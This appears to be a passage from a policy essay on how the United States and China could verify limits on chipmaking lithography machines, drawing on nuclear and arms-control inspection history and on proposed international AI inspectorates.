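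### Declared sites and undeclared ones

A long dispute about ABACC centres on the same gap. The IAEA's standard agreements are weak tools for finding undeclared nuclear work. The Additional Protocol strengthens them, partly by giving inspectors access to places where a state has declared no nuclear material, but neither Argentina nor Brazil has signed it.

*The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, a 2012 article by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, explains that in a state with a standard agreement and no Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, not that all the state's nuclear material has. Argentina and Brazil both received the narrower conclusion, despite having two inspectorates.

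The best evidence that other governments trusted ABACC is a June 2011 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 46 member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules. The group tightened its guidelines on selling equipment for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for weapons. A buyer would need an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", safeguards in cooperation with the IAEA that included a regional accounting and control arrangement. The Quadripartite Agreement met the second condition, so Argentina and Brazil could remain eligible without an Additional Protocol.

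Jonas and colleagues argue that the mutual inspections and a history free of problems persuaded the group. The Obama administration welcomed the new guidelines in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011). Washington had already supported ABACC in the 1990s with training and $400,000 for surveillance equipment. Marzo (2025) reports that ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced.

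However, the group's endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group decides by consensus, so Argentina and Brazil, both members, could each have blocked a rule that excluded them. Goorevich was chairing the group's consultative body when the article appeared, so he had an interest in defending the decision. The guidelines are also not legally binding, as Arms Control Today's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* notes.

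A month before the 2011 decision, the Carnegie Endowment (2011), a Washington think tank, warned that a regional arrangement such as ABACC could not replace the Additional Protocol or meet its objective. NTI nevertheless describes the decision as recognising the Quadripartite Agreement as an "alternative" to the protocol. Jonas and colleagues reject that reading. They interpret the decision's phrase "pending this" as a hope that both countries would eventually accept the protocol, or at least its main elements.

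The clause set no deadline, and that hope remains unfulfilled. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a survey by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, lists Brazil as having no Additional Protocol and urges Argentina to conclude one. The regional inspections continue, and in August 2026 ABACC was still reporting verification work with the IAEA.

ABACC probably made it easier for Argentina and Brazil to refuse stronger inspections, but did not cause their refusal. Costa, in a University of Brasília dissertation on their nuclear diplomacy between 1995 and 2008, found that both rejected the Additional Protocol in that period, before the suppliers' decision. Brazil has argued that the protocol requires more of states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers fail to disarm, and that it would be costly and hold back Brazilian industry. Those objections would exist without ABACC. But Brazil has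 also cited ABACC's mutual inspections as a reason not to sign, and that argument is weak, because Euratom's members without nuclear weapons have had an Additional Protocol in force since 2004.

A lithography inspectorate could face the same problem if, after several years of clean reports on SMIC's declared machines, Beijing argued that American inspectors had no reason to visit an undeclared building. The two governments should therefore agree in advance that "all declared machines are in order" and "there are no undeclared machines" are separate conclusions, each needing its own evidence. Inspectors who could not look for undeclared machines would have to say so in every report.

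### Whose signature would be believed

If the IAEA found that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments, it would refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, according to NTI. This would not work in a dispute between the United States and China, because both have a veto on the Council. A lithography finding would instead have to persuade governments and legislatures, and whether they believe it depends partly on who signs it.

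People tend to believe a report more when it goes against the interests of whoever signed it. Suppose an official from an uninvolved country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain Chinese plant is cheating, and then receives a report accusing it. If the report's signers would accuse a cheating plant with probability *a* and an honest one with probability *b*, the official should now put the probability of cheating at 0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*). The table uses invented values for *a* and *b*.

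| Who signs the accusation | Chance of accusing a cheating plant (*a*) | Chance of accusing an honest plant (*b*) | Official's belief that the plant cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington alone | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Washington and Beijing | 10% | 0.1% | 96% |
| An outside body | 70% | 5% | 78% |

A joint accusation is by far the most convincing, because Beijing would hardly ever sign one against an honest Chinese plant. But it would appear in only one in ten cases of cheating. Washington alone would catch nearly every case, but its accusation would leave the official thinking that the plant was probably innocent. An outside body would do fairly well at both catching cheating and convincing the official.

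A clean report on SMIC would do little to persuade Washington if only Chinese officials signed it, because they would probably clear the company anyway. If American inspectors who had looked for violations also signed it, sceptics in Congress would have a good reason to accept it. The outside body would therefore matter most for accusations, but it could also help with clean reports if members of Congress suspected that the White House had told its inspectors to overlook a violation to protect a trade deal.

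The two governments might also find it easier to accept an outside body that only rechecked samples than neutral members with votes in the governing body. The outside body could publish whether its results matched the inspectorate's and leave the governments to decide what to do. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" and Beijing's objections on sovereignty would still apply to some extent, but neither government would be giving outsiders the power to order anything.

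If the agreement were a treaty, it would need the support of two-thirds of the US senators voting, and opponents would ask to see evidence. China's National People's Congress rarely opposes the leadership in public, so in Beijing the leadership and the security agencies would be harder to convince, and they would worry more about espionage.

These demands conflict, because any evidence that satisfied senators could give Americans knowledge of Chinese chipmaking. The Quadripartite Agreement resolves a similar conflict in favour of secrecy. Under it, the IAEA may share details of its inspections only with its board and the staff who need them, and may publish summaries only if the states concerned agree. If a lithography agreement copied this rule, senators would have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

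A possible compromise is to let a few members of each legislature read the inspection files, with the process data removed, in a secure room. This would probably satisfy some senators, but one who already thought the arrangement was a mistake could easily argue that the important evidence had been removed.

ABACC had an advantage that the United States and China would lack. *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, a paper from the Rio de Janeiro think tank CEBRI, attributes ABACC's durability partly to experts who stayed in their jobs, symmetrical inspections and a shared interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. It also credits ABACC's insulation from foreign ministries, but that insulation is doubtful because foreign ministry officials sit on the ABACC Commission and one of them helped resolve the refusal that Marzo described.

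CEBRI's argument about shared interest is more convincing. CEBRI warns that ABACC's conditions do not transfer neatly to critical minerals, where countries compete for profits rather than restrain each other from catastrophe. Lithography involves both commercial competition and the risk of catastrophe. If Washington and Beijing limited the machines because they feared what advanced AI might do, each would have some reason to want honest findings. If either saw the limit mainly as a way to hold back the other's chip industry, even a careful report would look like part of that competition.

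### The Netherlands and Japan as third parties

The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Japan, home to Nikon and Canon, could supply engineers and instruments that an outside body would otherwise take years to acquire. But both are American allies that restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export controls in July 2023, shortly before the Dutch licensing rules took effect.

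Beijing has other reasons for distrust. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports of Nexperia's chips from its Chinese plant, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. China's relations with Japan also worsened that month, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response.

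Suspicion of this kind would cancel most of the benefit of a third party. If Beijing believed that a Dutch-led body would accuse an honest Chinese plant 20 per cent of the time and a cheating one 70 per cent of the time, an accusation would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20 per cent to only 47 per cent. An accusation from Washington alone would raise it to 43 per cent, which is only slightly lower.

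Washington would have the opposite worry, because the Dutch government has resisted the MATCH Act and a clean report on SMIC would help ASML keep selling and servicing machines in China. A Dutch accusation that cost ASML business should therefore be fairly credible, but Beijing would probably assume that American pressure outweighed the lost sales.

The Netherlands and Japan would be more useful for supplying evidence than for judging the findings. ASML and Nikon know which machines they shipped to China, and their governments could give the inspectorate a list of serial numbers. Chinese officials could check the list by looking at the machines in the plant, without having to trust anyone's opinion. Like ASML's own records, the list would leave out Chinese-made machines, and it could be out of date for machines that owners had resold.

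The Netherlands and Japan could also decide, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for Argentina and Brazil, whether the inspectorate's findings were good enough to justify exports. For example, the Dutch could license ASML to service a Chinese plant for a year at a time, as long as the inspectorate had verified the plant's logs and the outside body's sample had turned up no false records. Such findings might also reassure other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) similarly argues that Argentina and Brazil benefit when their neighbours have no serious worries about their nuclear programmes.

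However, the suppliers made their decision in 2011, after 17 years of joint work between ABACC and the IAEA. A new lithography inspectorate would have no such record, so the first licences would have to be short and easy to withdraw. They would also depend on the United States, which has pressed the Dutch to restrict servicing and could use its own export controls against ASML if it disagreed with a licence.

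## What Washington and Moscow accepted, refused and abandoned

The members of ABACC and Euratom agreed to inspections while their relations were improving, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile when they began negotiating over inspectors in 1946. Washington and Moscow were hostile again when their last inspection treaty expired in 2026. Washington twice proposed an international inspectorate that neither side could block, and Moscow refused both times. In 1987 the two governments agreed to inspect each other, an arrangement that worked well until they no longer wanted it.

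### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every nuclear plant that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect all other nuclear work. It would hire its staff for their competence and, as far as possible, from many countries. Euratom's inspectors have much less power because they only check plants that others run.

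Baruch argued that ownership would make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors who found anyone else running one would need no further proof of a violation. The equivalent for lithography would be a joint body that owned every advanced machine and rented time on them to chipmakers. Any machine in private hands would then be a violation, whatever was in its log. Intel and SMIC would be very unlikely to give up their machines, but the rule could cover a narrower class, such as spare machines in sealed storage.

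Baruch also wanted punishment for violations to be certain. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties, so he insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing bombs only after the controls were working. It refused to give up the bomb earlier because it was demobilising its army quickly and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

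Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that would ban the bomb first. In February 1947 he told the Security Council that the American plan was one-sided and meant to secure a monopoly for one country, according to the Council's record, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He defended the veto as the basis of the Council's work, in remarks that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces. In March he added that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past).

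In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow would keep its veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces cables from Stalin's files, reports that Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, had warned a month earlier that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether.

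The UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it with its veto.

A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The order of steps divided the two countries at least as much as the veto did. The United States already had the bomb and wanted controls first, which the Soviet Union suspected would keep it behind.

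If an agreement on lithography machines froze both countries' fleets as they are, American chipmakers would keep their EUV machines and China would have none. Beijing could then call the inspectorate a way to protect a monopoly, as Gromyko did with Baruch's Authority. A limit on total output that applied equally to both countries would be harder to attack on those grounds, but Washington would give up more of its lead.

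### The test-ban control commission

The two governments came closer to a joint inspectorate when they and Britain opened talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That summer, experts from eight countries had designed a network to detect explosions. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a plan for 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. Each post would have 30 specialists, or about 5,000 people across the land posts. Inspectors would also visit the sites of suspicious tremors, since the instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake.

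Washington and London wanted an international organisation with international staff and decisions by majority vote. Moscow wanted a control commission with equal numbers of Western and communist seats, at most one seat for non-aligned countries, and unanimity on every decision. UNIDIR describes the American idea as impartial verification and the Soviet one as reciprocal verification, in which each party judges whether the other is complying.

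The Soviet Union was a closed society that might test underground in secret, so Americans did not want every inspection to require Soviet consent. Soviet officials thought the West would use the network for spying and wanted to keep control of all operations on their own territory.

The two sides moved closer for a time. Moscow agreed that a single neutral administrator could run the system, and in 1961 the United States offered the two blocs equal seats on the commission, with four Western, four communist and three neutral members. If six of the 11 votes had been enough for a finding against the Soviet Union, the four Western members would have needed two of the three neutrals. If each neutral voted for a finding with the invented probabilities used earlier (0.8 on good evidence and 0.2 on weak), the Western members would have obtained one about 90 per cent of the time on good evidence and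 10 per cent on weak evidence.

On 21 March 1961, before hearing the latest American proposals, the Soviet negotiator made a new demand that three people replace the single administrator. One each would come from the communist, Western and uncommitted countries, and they could act only if all three agreed. Diplomats called this arrangement the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

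The American negotiator Dean, in *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, called the troika "an absolute veto" on the control system. He could only guess at Moscow's motive, and one of his five guesses was that it wanted to provoke the United States into ending the talks and taking the blame. In the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, the presidential adviser John McCloy argued that the troika would nullify the idea of independent inspection and set a precedent for every later disarmament agreement.

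Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev explained his objection to a single administrator in a speech on 15 June, translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (1961), a US agency that monitored foreign radio. He said events in the Congo had made him cautious. The Congolese government had asked the United Nations for help against Belgium, and he thought Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had carried out the UN's decisions to suit the colonial powers. He blamed this for the murder of Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba. He argued that a single administrator with authority over Soviet territory could likewise let the West spy there. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennedy reported that Khrushchev had told him in Vienna that there was no such thing as a neutral person.

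In the same speech Khrushchev offered to accept inspectors without a veto once all countries had disarmed completely, arguing that states without armies would have no military secrets. This would have delayed such inspections until there was least left to find. Beijing could similarly promise full access to chip plants once the United States had lifted its export controls and the two countries were no longer competing.

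Moscow may have had a real grievance over the Congo, but other evidence suggests that it was losing interest in a test ban. Kennedy left Vienna with that impression. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and soon set off the largest nuclear explosion ever. In November it proposed that each country rely on its own detection equipment, without international teams, according to United Nations records from 1962. The Geneva conference adjourned indefinitely on 29 January 1962.

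The two sides also still disagreed on the number of inspections. The United States and Britain had asked for 20 a year in April 1961 and 12 in August 1962. By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven, while Moscow was offering two or three. The treaty that the three governments signed that August left underground tests legal. It banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect from a distance, so it needed no inspectors.

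A lithography agreement could not easily shrink in the same way. Satellite images can show a new chip plant, its power lines and its deliveries, but not which patterns the machines inside are printing. If the two governments failed to agree on inspectors, they would have little evidence beyond customs records and ASML's accounts.

### Permanent monitors at two factories

Moscow began to change its position under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 it accepted short-notice inspections of military exercises on its territory under an agreement among 35 states. In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

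Washington grew more cautious about inspections as Moscow became more willing to accept them. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere. In August 1987 they reduced their demands, partly because intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet officials in American plants. The United States would probably also reconsider a demand for access to any building in Shanghai if China asked for the same access in Arizona.

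Each government sent its own officials. The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency within the Defense Department. In the summer of 1988 its teams visited more than 100 sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to check the Soviet declaration, while Soviet teams visited about 30 American ones. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. This allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, in addition to visits to watch the destruction of missiles.

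The short-notice procedure kept inspectors' plans secret without an agency like ABACC. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there. Inspectors already held two-year visas, so a visa application did not reveal a particular visit. The same procedure would work for chip plants whose machines had sealed log recorders.

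The treaty also put permanent monitors at one factory in each country. Thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched everything that left its gate, while Soviet monitors did the same at a Hercules rocket-motor plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026). Votkinsk had built the banned SS-20 missile and still built the SS-25, a legal, longer-range missile. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, so the Americans measured vehicles and X-rayed the canisters to see what was inside.

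The arrangement survived at least one serious quarrel. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides had not agreed on how the X-ray machine should work. Washington protested, and the two governments then agreed on the procedures. They did not need an outside judge because both still wanted the treaty.

Votkinsk is a good precedent for counting Chinese-made lithography machines at the factory gate, where monitors could also open an occasional crate. The monitors would have little to do at Aishengna's current output. But a lithography agreement would lack the symmetry of the INF Treaty, because the United States has no comparable factory. ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, so Beijing might ask to put monitors there, which would need the Dutch government's consent.

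Permanent American monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, until that treaty expired in December 2009. By then the Russian monitors had left Utah, and Moscow disliked an arrangement that applied only to its own factory. The next treaty, New START, did not include permanent monitoring.

### Eighteen inspections a year

New START came into force in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places that held only undeployed ones. Inspectors chose a missile after they arrived, the host uncovered its front end, and the inspectors counted the warheads. The host could put covers over the warheads so that the inspectors learned how many there were but little about their design.

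Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number, and the two governments notified each other whenever they moved or changed one of these weapons. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, as well as full lists twice a year. An inspector at a base could compare the numbers there with the latest list. Lithography machines already have serial numbers and move much less often, so the record-keeping would be easier.

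American and Russian teams made 328 inspections before the visits stopped in March 2020. The maximum for both sides over nine full years was 324, so they must have used nearly all their quota. In 1963 Moscow would not accept seven visits a year, but by the 2010s it was receiving 18.

A Bilateral Consultative Commission handled practical problems. It was supposed to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and it met 19 times. It had no neutral members and could decide nothing unless both governments agreed, so it could not keep the treaty operating when one government wanted to stop. The arrangement was enough for technical matters, such as how to show that a converted submarine tube could no longer launch a missile, although Russia continued to dispute some American conversions.

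### The end of the INF Treaty

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, 13 years after it began, as the two governments had agreed, but the ban on missiles continued. In 2013 the United States told Russia that it suspected a violation, and in July 2014 it said publicly that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just within the limit, and accused the United States of placing launchers at a missile defence site in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles.

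The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which also consisted of two delegations, met in November 2016 for the first time in more than a decade and again in December 2017, but neither meeting settled the dispute. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container to foreign officers near Moscow. The Americans stayed away, arguing that inspecting a stationary missile could not establish its range. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

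A supranational inspectorate might have helped establish some of the facts. If its powers had continued after 2001, it could have examined the launchers in Romania and perhaps visited the test range in Russia. But the case against the 9M729 rested on secret American intelligence about flight tests, and Washington was reluctant to reveal how it had obtained that intelligence. A Russian government that had secretly built the missile would also have had good reason to keep inspectors away from it.

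A finding would also not have removed Washington's other objection to the treaty. Trump complained in 2018 that it restrained the United States while China, which had never joined, built as many missiles of this type as it liked. An inspectorate cannot make a limit attractive to a government that thinks a third country is gaining from it. A lithography agreement would raise the same worry if a country outside it could buy or build machines freely.

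### The end of New START

In March 2020 the two governments paused New START inspections because of Covid-19. They extended the treaty for five years in early 2021 but could not agree on how to resume visits. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection. Russia said that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching America, which Washington denied. Russia then postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission planned for late November in Cairo.

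On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but promised to keep to its numerical limits. He cited Western support for Ukraine, including alleged Western help with Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases. The United States stopped sending its own data and notifications later that year. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, without inspections, but the two countries signed nothing to replace the treaty.

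The 2020 pause is the one that a different kind of inspectorate would most likely have prevented. The IAEA kept visiting nuclear sites during the pandemic, in part by chartering aircraft for the first time in its history. But the chemical weapons inspectorate postponed much of its work, so having an international staff did not guarantee that inspections would continue. Inspectors who already lived beside the site, as the Americans once did at Votkinsk, would have had much less trouble, and two governments can arrange that without a supranational body. Sealed recorders on lithography machines would also keep collecting evidence when nobody could travel.

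It is harder to imagine any inspectorate preventing Russia's suspension in 2023. Even a court order like those available to Euratom would have relied on Russian officials to enforce it, and Russia's record in the Council of Europe suggests they would have refused. As a member, Russia had agreed to be bound by the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2015 it passed a law that let its own Constitutional Court declare such judgments unenforceable. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the Council expelled Russia, and Russia stopped carrying out new judgments.

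Whether inspections lapse depends on the length of the treaty. New START needed a new agreement by a fixed day, when the two governments were barely talking. A permanent body could have made a difference to the expiry if its treaty, like Euratom's, had no end date. But the United States and China could choose an open-ended term for party-on-party inspection just as easily. Under either arrangement, a lithography agreement that continued until one side gave notice would let inspectors keep working without a new agreement.

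### Counting the treaties

The American and Russian choice to inspect each other is typical of bilateral arms control treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted inspectors into three types: officials of the parties, staff of a new organisation created by the treaty, and staff of an existing organisation. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own officials in 95 per cent of cases. They used institutional inspectors in 4.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.4 per cent in multilateral treaties.

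They attribute the difference to the difficulty of coordination. Two countries need only two inspection teams, one in each direction. If each of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members inspected all the others, there would be 37,056 one-way arrangements. A shared inspectorate solves this problem, and they add that its findings are harder to dismiss as political. They focus mainly on a future multilateral treaty on AI, for which they recommend an institution.

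The figures are only weak evidence that the United States and China should use their own officials. The data cover at most 99 mechanisms, so a rate of 4.9 per cent can only mean two or three bilateral cases with institutional inspectors, too few to show much about how often such inspectorates succeed. The article doesn't name these cases, though ABACC is an obvious candidate.

The bilateral cases are also not independent. Several come from the same treaty, and many of the best-known bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty on missile defences, INF and START, were between Washington and Moscow. A large part of the 95 per cent therefore probably comes from one pair of governments making the same choice repeatedly. They made it after Moscow refused an international authority in 1946 and a neutral administrator in 1961.

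Few of the states that accepted inspection by an institution chose it freely either. American pressure helped push Euratom's members towards inspection, and the NPT required it of states without nuclear weapons. The statistics show which arrangements governments agreed to under these pressures, not whether the inspectors found violations or how long the arrangements lasted.

Another of the article's findings, which may be more useful for lithography, is that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own officials did. Permanent organisations can spread the cost of cameras, seals and data links over many years and sites. But the Americans also ran expensive equipment at Votkinsk for years, so two governments can do this themselves if the site is important enough.

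### What China has accepted

China was not a party to the INF Treaty or New START. In 2020 it refused an American invitation to join three-way nuclear talks with Russia because, it said, its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. China nevertheless has more experience with foreign inspectors than that refusal suggests.

Most of that record comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs about 100 inspectors from many countries. Since 1997, its inspectors have visited declared plants in China several hundred times, and the inspectorate chooses the plants. These are civilian factories with commercial secrets, so China has long experience of letting foreigners check an industrial site while its managers cover what is irrelevant to the inspection.

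OPCW inspectors also watch the recovery and destruction of chemical weapons that Japanese troops left in China at the end of the Second World War. Beijing has good reason to welcome these inspections, because Japan pays for the work and the inspections document a Japanese obligation. Nobody knows how China would respond to a challenge inspection, since it has never faced one.

Nuclear inspections in China are narrower. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China has no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards, but since 1989 it has offered a list of civilian sites where the agency may choose to apply them. Under an arrangement with Russia and China, the agency has applied safeguards at an enrichment plant that Russia supplied. China was also the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002, though its version mainly concerns nuclear cooperation with countries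 that have no nuclear weapons.

China has also accepted party-on-party inspection. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limits troops and weapons within 100 kilometres of their shared borders. Chinese officers inspect units on the other side, and joint teams from the four other countries inspect Chinese ones. China's relations with these neighbours were improving at the time.

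Beijing has been much less willing to give inspectors raw data in a politically dangerous dispute. Early in 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization visited Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19, and some members complained that they did not get detailed records of the first cases. The organisation later proposed a second phase that included laboratory audits, but a Chinese vice health minister rejected the plan. Inspectors asking for SMIC's exposure logs would be seeking raw data in a similarly tense dispute.

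The closest precedent in the chip industry is the US Commerce Department's visits to Chinese companies. Under a 2004 understanding, the department can check whether buyers of controlled American goods are using them as promised. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits, and its officials usually attend. American officials complained for years of long delays. In October 2022 the department announced that it could put a company on a list that makes buying American goods harder if a government prevented a check for 60 days, and on a stricter list after another 60 days.

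The visits then became easier to arrange. In December 2022 the department took about 25 Chinese companies and institutions off the first list after completing its checks, and in August 2023 it removed 27 more. Beijing evidently allows American officials into Chinese companies when it would otherwise lose supplies it wants. But the 2004 understanding gives Chinese officials no matching right to visit American companies, and the checks cover particular purchases, not a plant's entire production.

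## Proposed AI inspectorates, and one disputed lithography record

Washington and Moscow inspected each other with their own officials, while Euratom gave the work to a single permanent body. Researchers planning for an agreement on AI have mostly proposed a mixture of the two. Their designs concentrate on data centres, where companies train and run AI models, but the most detailed one also covers chip plants. All the designs have to deal with rivals who need the same evidence and do not trust each other to handle it.

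### A council that either member can block

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. The draft treaty would ban the largest training runs, the computations that create AI models, and would put every sizeable cluster of AI chips in buildings open to inspectors.

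The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, whose decisions would need the consent of both. A Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations, choose monitoring methods and coordinate inspections, but either government could veto its decisions. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Neither government alone could dismiss the Director-General, but either could refuse a second term, so a Director-General who wanted one would have a reason not to offend either government.

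National inspectors would keep an important role, because American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a medium-sized training run in writing before it could start. A lithography agreement could require the same two written approvals for machine upgrades, since inspectors might otherwise discover an upgrade only months later.

Each government would also run its own verification effort, based on its intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both of them all its information unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe the governments would insist on doing their own analysis, and the history of INF and New START supports this view. Sharing the data would also make a deadlock less damaging, because American analysts would have it even if the Council adopted no finding.

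Unfiltered sharing would be a serious drawback for exposure logs, however, because anything the technical body learned about SMIC's process would reach American intelligence. Under another clause, challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, so they would have to remove the process data inside the plant, before the joint office received anything.

The draft treats lithography machines more strictly than chips. Members could usually sell chips to each other, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent, so either government could stop an ASML delivery to the other. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last a few years, while a country that had built a chip industry could leave the agreement and keep making chips for many more. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. A separate article would restrict research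 that advances AI chip manufacturing, which would hold back Chinese companies trying to catch up with ASML.

The rule on challenge inspections is the draft's main weakness. Scher and colleagues say they modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. But their draft requires the whole Council to agree, and the accused country may be one of the Council's two members. Both sides must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Even a government that consented could use the five days it is allowed to explain itself and a further 24 hours to open the site.

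The greater danger comes after a deadlock, when a member with "credible evidence" of prohibited work could, as a last resort, sabotage the other side's AI chips with a cyberattack or destroy them by military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but its consensus rule would let the attacker block any criticism. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules would deter cheating and limit abuse. But one nuclear power's promise not to retaliate against another is hard to believe, and a dispute over a plant's records is a poor reason to risk retaliation.

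They admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and describe their numerical limits as guesses. They suggest that the two governments work toward the treaty in stages, first making a joint declaration, then setting up secure channels and exchanging confidential data every year, and later testing inspection methods together. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 roughly matches the start of the second stage.

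### Alarms that need no accuser

Governments are reluctant to accuse each other formally, as the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want some inspections to start without an accusation. Their proposal, which came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, has three layers:

- a monitoring network that collects data on electricity use, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteer
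- visits to sites, either routine or in response to an anomaly or a government's request
- a right of challenge that an unusual pattern of computing sets off automatically

They argue that governments hold back from challenging a suspect that a great power protects, so verification should not depend on anyone's willingness to accuse. This reasoning fits the many-member treaty they had in mind. Between the United States and China, the suspect would be a great power and its accuser would be its main rival, so too many accusations might be a bigger risk than too few. An automatic alarm would still be useful, because it would let Washington ask for a visit without revealing intelligence and make it harder for Beijing to call the visit a political stunt.

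The two governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly, which would be difficult because each would want a threshold that rarely flagged its own plants. The proposed data would also miss most cheating at a chip plant. A few hundred extra wafers would barely change its electricity bill, and export statistics would show only the machines that crossed a border. A version for lithography machines would need their exposure logs.

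Andersson Sundén and colleagues list several reasons why arms control is an imperfect model for AI, and not all of them apply equally to lithography. They note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Lithography engineers probably earn less than those AI engineers. The researchers also warn that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, faster than inspection rules usually do. Lithography machines stay in use much longer, so their inspectors would have more time to adapt.

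### Who should read the records

Inspectors with access can often do the work of technology that does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check each other, and finds that most of the technical methods need years of development but physical inspections could begin at once. American officials could likewise start reading logs in Chinese plants before anyone had built a tamper-proof recorder, although Chinese chipmakers would dislike this kind of access most.

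*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to check a country's data without showing it to the rival. The inspected country's computers would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from each piece of data. The code reveals nothing useful about the data, but it no longer matches if anyone later changes the data. When a question arose, the country would send the encrypted data to a data centre on neutral territory whose equipment both sides had examined. Software there would check the data against the codes and then against the rules, give both governments the result, and delete the data.

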